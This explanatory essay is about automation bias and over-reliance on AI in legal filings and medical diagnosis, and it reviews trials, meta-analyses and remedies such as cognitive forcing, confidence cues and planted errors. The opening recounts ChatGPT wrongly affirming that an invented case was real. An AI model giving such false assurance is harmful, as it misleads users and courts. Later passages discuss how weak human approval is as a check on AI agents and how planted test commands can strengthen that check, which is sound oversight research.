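In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that after a reasonable inquiry its legal arguments have a basis in the law. Lawyers may use AI, but doing so does not excuse them from this duty. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and submitted a brief that cited invented decisions. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it had answered yes. A colleague signed the brief without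 checking the citations. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and made clear that they would have fared much better if they had admitted the problem when the other side first questioned the cases.

This is nearly the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the lawyers chose the tool, could have checked everything it produced, and had promised the court that they had done so. Some of the misplaced trust was in a person, since the colleague relied on another lawyer, who relied on ChatGPT.

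Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material fabricated by AI. By the end of 2025 it contained several hundred decisions from many countries. At the least, they show that some people don't check even when the rule is clear, checking is easy and their reputation is at risk. The same risk would probably do less to make doctors check, since checking is much harder for them.

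But the count can't show whether sanctions deter lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Suppose lawyers submit 10,000 AI-assisted filings in one year and 1 per cent contain an invented citation, which makes 100 cases. If sanctions then halve that rate while the number of AI-assisted filings grows to 100,000 a year, the count rises to 500, even though there would have been 1,000 cases without the sanctions.

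The database includes only invented citations that someone notices, and judges and opposing lawyers now find more of them because they know what to look for. Many of the cases also involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard of the sanctions. To measure deterrence, a researcher could check the citations in a random sample of lawyers' filings before and after a court imposes a well-publicised penalty, and compare the change with the change in similar courts that imposed none.

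## What reduces automation bias, and at what cost

Lawyers threatened with sanctions still have to work out for themselves how to check what an AI system has written. Other remedies change what people see before they decide, how they practise, or which part of the job they do. Any of these remedies can reduce over-reliance and still make results worse.

In the table of 100 cases at the beginning, the doctor with the AI system was right in 88 of the 90 cases with right advice and 3 of the 10 with wrong advice, or 91 in all. Suppose a warning leads the doctor to get six of the 10 cases with wrong advice right, but also to reject good advice in four more cases. The doctor now shows much less automation bias but gets 90 cases right, one fewer than before. A hospital might still prefer this if following the system's wrong advice is more dangerous than rejecting its good advice, but it can only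 make that choice if somebody has measured both effects.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a routine before it leads to a mistake. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), under the name cognitive forcing. An interface can make users commit to an answer before it shows the system's, or it can withhold some of the information. Users who have already answered can compare the advice with their own answer, so they are more likely to notice a disagreement.

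*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in early results, cognitive forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. A company that wants people to enjoy its product therefore has a reason to leave those versions out.

Forcing doesn't always work, since people can type a required answer without thinking about it first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people who need forcing most.

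Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two orders of answering among 70 American physicians working with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. For each written case, one group gave a diagnosis before seeing the system's analysis, and the other saw the analysis first. In both groups, the system then listed where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

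The physicians who answered first scored 75 per cent with their usual reference sources and 82 per cent after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85 per cent, and the AI system alone averaged 87 per cent. The three-point difference between the two groups of physicians could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the analysis first did about 9 per cent better, a statistically significant difference. Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first took about a minute and a half longer per case.

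Seeing advice early helps when the advice is usually right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's advice later scored lower than those who saw it early. The trial can't show how much protection from wrong advice they got in return, because the researchers did not plant errors in it. Some protection would have been useful, since seeing the AI's analysis lowered their scores on diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, though it raised them in 52.

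The order also affected the system's answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In about 14 of 29 sampled cases, the system's list then included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with one of 29 when the system went first. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, and a physician who takes the agreement as confirmation may become more confident in a mistake. Designers could avoid this by having the system complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding that analysis until the physician has finished.

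In a live consultation, physicians may have no good moment to answer before the AI does. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance on a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming their first ideas.

A more drastic form of forcing is to give no recommendation at all. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, the participants who had only tools for exploring the evidence improved the most from the first half to the second at telling whether a theme was present. They were also the slowest, so this approach would suit a few difficult decisions better than a long list of routine ones.

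### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, as they did for readers of the exam questions described earlier. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

Anyone can check a completed sudoku by going through the rows and columns, even if they couldn't have solved it. A paragraph on why a patient probably has lupus is much harder to check, because the doctor has to repeat most of the diagnosis. A link to the exact line in the patient's record that supports a claim would probably help the doctor more than a longer argument.

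People may also need to find out afterwards whether they were right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind those results. Only ten had given any participants the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

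Both teams measured results with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.3 means a difference of 3 points. Here, g compares the joint performance of the person and the AI to that of whichever did better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, so the two did worse together than the better one did alone. With both explanations and feedback, g was 0.30, but the uncertainty range (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero.

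Feedback would let people learn which explanations to believe. But none of the studies compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't, and only 24 of the results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways.

### Warnings, error rates and confidence signals

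Many chatbots warn that they can make mistakes. The warning is the same under every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, warnings reduced the errors people adopted from an AI system but did not eliminate them.

A known error rate is more informative, and it made mock jurors more forgiving of radiologists, but a doctor can't use a single figure to decide when to disagree. A doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time, and knows only that the system is right 90 per cent of the time, would do best to follow it in every case. Error rates for different kinds of cases would be more useful. If the doctor knew the system was right on 95 per cent of ordinary scans but only 60 per cent of scans from patients with earlier surgery, they would know to spend more time on the scans from surgical patients.

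A signal that changes from case to case could direct a doctor's attention more precisely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. Their first trial had found that even physicians trained to use AI followed its errors. In the new trial, 72 physicians, also trained to use AI, each diagnosed six written cases and could open ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each one. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

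The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that it could be wrong. The second was a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colour depended on the average of the confidence ratings that three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) generated for the recommendation. Red meant an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant one above it but below 100 per cent, and green meant 100 per cent.

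Reviewers who did not know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. The gain is worthwhile if it holds up, though the true effect could be very small.

It is unclear whether the cues also led physicians to reject more of the correct advice, because Qazi and colleagues report a single score for all six cases in their abstract. If scores on the three sound cases didn't change, the gain on the three flawed cases was about 15 points, but if scores on the sound cases fell by 5 points, the gain on the flawed ones was about 20. The registration included a plan to compare cases by the signal they received, and that comparison would help settle the question.

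The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial doesn't show which of them helped. The accuracy figure may have made people more careful in general, or the traffic light may have shown them where the errors were. If it was the traffic light, some physicians may have switched from following one AI system to following three others, which works as long as the light is right.

Suppose the advice is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the light turns red for eight of those ten and for nine of the other 90. A red light then means a 47 per cent chance that the advice is wrong, and any other colour means about a 2 per cent chance. A busy doctor could reasonably check only the red cases. But if the light turns red for only three of the ten errors, and for the same nine correct cases, the other seven errors are among the 88 cases that seem safe. A doctor who has learned to rely on the light would probably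 miss them, including some they would have caught without it.

Signals could easily be worse in a clinic than in the trial. The researchers had written the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was judging mistakes it had not made. When a model makes its own mistake, it may also assign high confidence to it, and so may other models trained on similar text. The light's colour also depends on comparing stated confidence with measured accuracy. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90 per cent and the models routinely state 95 per cent confidence in bad advice, the light will never turn red. Researchers could measure the harm by comparing physicians whose light misses known errors with physicians who have no light.

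### Training, planted errors and practice

Teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced only their errors of commission. Some teachers now add practice to such lessons. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limitations, then did exercises in a web application that included a chatbot.

Practice can provide the feedback that real work often lacks, because a radiologist who reads a scan from an archive can learn within seconds whether it contained a tumour. Trainers can also choose cases that the hospital's own system gets wrong, so the radiologist learns where that system fails. Radiologists would need new practice cases whenever the developer updated the system, because its mistakes might change.

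Planted errors bring some of this into daily work. In airport security, for example, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn immediately whether they missed one, and their employer learns how well the screening works. The experiment in which an automated monitor's reliability rose and fell gives some reason to expect that planted errors would also keep people more alert.

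Planted errors also give people more reason to check. In the earlier example, a programmer had to check 1,250 of an AI agent's commands to catch a dangerous one. If the company planted one fake dangerous command in every 50, the programmer would catch one about every 60 checks. If each missed fake meant half an hour of retraining, careful checking would save the programmer about as much time as it took.

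The fakes take time to check, and they must do no damage if someone approves them. They also have to resemble real errors. Someone who learns to spot a crude fake, such as a command to delete everything, may still approve a command that sends a password to the wrong server. The scores are meant to test the system, but employers may be tempted to use them to punish operators who have been given too much to check.

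Regular work without AI is meant to maintain skills, but it can harm patients. If 20 of 1,000 scans contained an aneurysm, residents like those in the aneurysm study would miss about six without the software and probably none with it. Practicing on archived scans avoids this harm and takes only extra time. Occasional days without AI may not be enough to maintain skills anyway, since the Polish colonoscopy doctors had such days and may still have lost skill.

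### Dividing the work

All these measures are meant to make people better at checking. An organisation could instead give the person a part of the task that the machine does not do, or remove the person from the task.

Vaccaro and colleagues compared how well people did when working with AI to how well the person or the AI system did alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using almost entirely new experiments.

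| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All, published 2020–2023 | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI when alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Generative AI, 2026 update | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 in the first analysis and 0.53 in the second. A hospital that only compares doctors with and without AI will therefore often see an improvement, even where the AI system would have done even better alone. Most researchers make the same comparison. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 update include a measurement of the AI system alone.

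The 2026 update also links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. This is consistent with the evidence that explanations can raise over-reliance. If an explanation persuades people to follow a system that is usually right, their average performance will rise even if they catch fewer of its mistakes.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. The people judging hotel reviews had little basis for choosing between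 their own opinion and the AI's.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but with so few results this could be chance. In the 2026 update, when experiments included some division of labour, people and AI together did significantly better than people alone, and significantly better than whichever of the two did better alone.

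This is encouraging, but researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks that are easy to divide, and such tasks may suit collaboration anyway. The update also relied on AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The human audits were small, with 30 papers at each stage, and Vaccaro and colleagues carried them out themselves.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested dividing work between doctors and a chatbot in real clinics, where the chatbot helped prepare consultations with specialists. The researchers checked whether doctors simply copied its assessments by trying to tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not, and they did little better than chance. The doctors evidently did not adopt a new style or diagnostic habits from the chatbot. They could still have copied particular mistakes, because a few bad diagnoses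 would hardly change the overall pattern of their notes.

### Whether to remove the human check

Once an AI system is much better than the person checking it, the person can easily do more harm than good. Let p be the system's accuracy, b the share of its errors that the person corrects, and a the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The check raises accuracy only if

(1 − p) × b > p × a, or b ÷ a > p ÷ (1 − p).

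If a system is right 90 per cent of the time, a person checking its answers improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. In the study of Barrett's oesophagus, the endoscopists ended with the right diagnosis in 36 per cent of the cases the system got wrong, and the wrong diagnosis in 19 per cent of those it got right. The ratio was 1.9, but it needed to be above 5.7 for them to be more accurate than the system alone.

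Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and three co-authors applied this argument to medicine in JAMA in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they write that keeping people in the loop to correct AI errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI to be ready to do some medical tasks alone by 2030.

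Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes evidence including the 2024 meta-analysis and a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a 302-case subset. In another, a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed about four times as many difficult cases as physicians did. But those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few would do when faced with a difficult case.

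Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Some of them also stand to gain if regulators accept their argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both it and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio. These interests are a reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't affect the arithmetic.

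Critics can reply that averages hide where the errors fall. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have ordinary symptoms, and the system diagnoses 99 per cent of them correctly. The other 50 have unusual symptoms, and the system diagnoses 60 per cent of them correctly, compared with 80 per cent for a doctor. If the doctor decides only the unusual cases, ten more patients get the right diagnosis than with the system alone. If the doctor also reviews the ordinary cases and wrongly changes 2 per cent of the correct diagnoses, about 19 patients lose a correct diagnosis, while the doctor can correct at most ten of the system's errors. The critics' point is therefore a good reason to send unusual cases to a doctor, but it does little to justify having the doctor approve every diagnosis.

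Someone still has to recognise the unusual cases. An AI system can do part of this by declining to answer. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of simple complaints in virtual urgent care, in which the system gave no recommendation about a fifth of the time. But a system can't hand over an unusual case that it misclassifies as ordinary.

Conditions can also change after the tests, for example when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating a different group of patients. If nobody looks at the cases, a fall in the AI's accuracy may go unnoticed until patients come to harm. Hospitals can guard against this without letting doctors overrule every answer, by having doctors independently read a random sample of cases each month. In a sample of 200, a fall in accuracy from 97 to 90 per cent would raise the expected number of errors from six to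 20, enough to prompt an investigation.

Accuracy is also only part of good care. A patient may prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects, and that choice can't be scored against a correct answer. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that researchers have mostly tested AI on separate steps, such as choosing a test, when what matters is whether patients do better. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI system improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial is a reason not to treat high test scores as proof of better health, but it is not evidence that clinicians do better than AI alone, because the system was assisting clinicians.

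Someone must also answer for mistakes. According to epocrates' summary of the JAMA essay, regulation and liability rules assume a supervising human, and there is no payment category for care without a clinician. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Patients may want a physician involved, which is a reason to have a doctor explain the treatment and take responsibility for it. But it doesn't follow that the doctor should be able to override each diagnosis, and a hospital or developer could be made to pay for errors even without a doctor in that role.

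The formula above also weights all mistakes equally. A missed emergency might do 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral. If the doctor's corrections prevent missed emergencies and the doctor's mistakes cause only unnecessary referrals, a doctor checking a system that is right 99 per cent of the time would then need a ratio of only about five to do more good than harm. A doctor who may send patients for more care, but not cancel care that the system recommends, would come close to meeting that condition.

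### What developers and healthcare companies have adopted

Anthropic's test with planted commands showed that human approval was a weak check on its AI agent. Showing that the automated check, now the default, is safe requires a separate test of what it lets through.

The healthcare company Included Health offered an AI assistant to half of its patients from June to August 2025. It sorted conversations into standard, high-risk and emergency cases, and for seven weeks physicians, nurses and a pharmacist reviewed every clinical interaction each day. The company reports that the assistant was highly accurate. But the same reviewers judged its accuracy, so any errors they overlooked would have made it seem more accurate than it was. Planting errors in the conversations would have shown how often the reviewers missed them.

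Automated safety checks can give the people supervising an AI more work. A trial registration listed by UCSF describes an earlier system that applied general safety rules to AI care plans and raised about 30 or more flags per patient encounter. The flags were uninformative, and its trial found no benefit. The replacement system tailors its checks to the patient, but the new trial is too small to show whether this system reduces hazards.

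Another company, Waymark, plans to compare a language model that has a safety prompt with one that also has a verification layer called ANCHOR. The trial will enrol 240 people in three states over 12 weeks. According to its registration on Clinical Trials Finder, the trial will test whether the system is feasible to use, but is too small to establish whether ANCHOR works.
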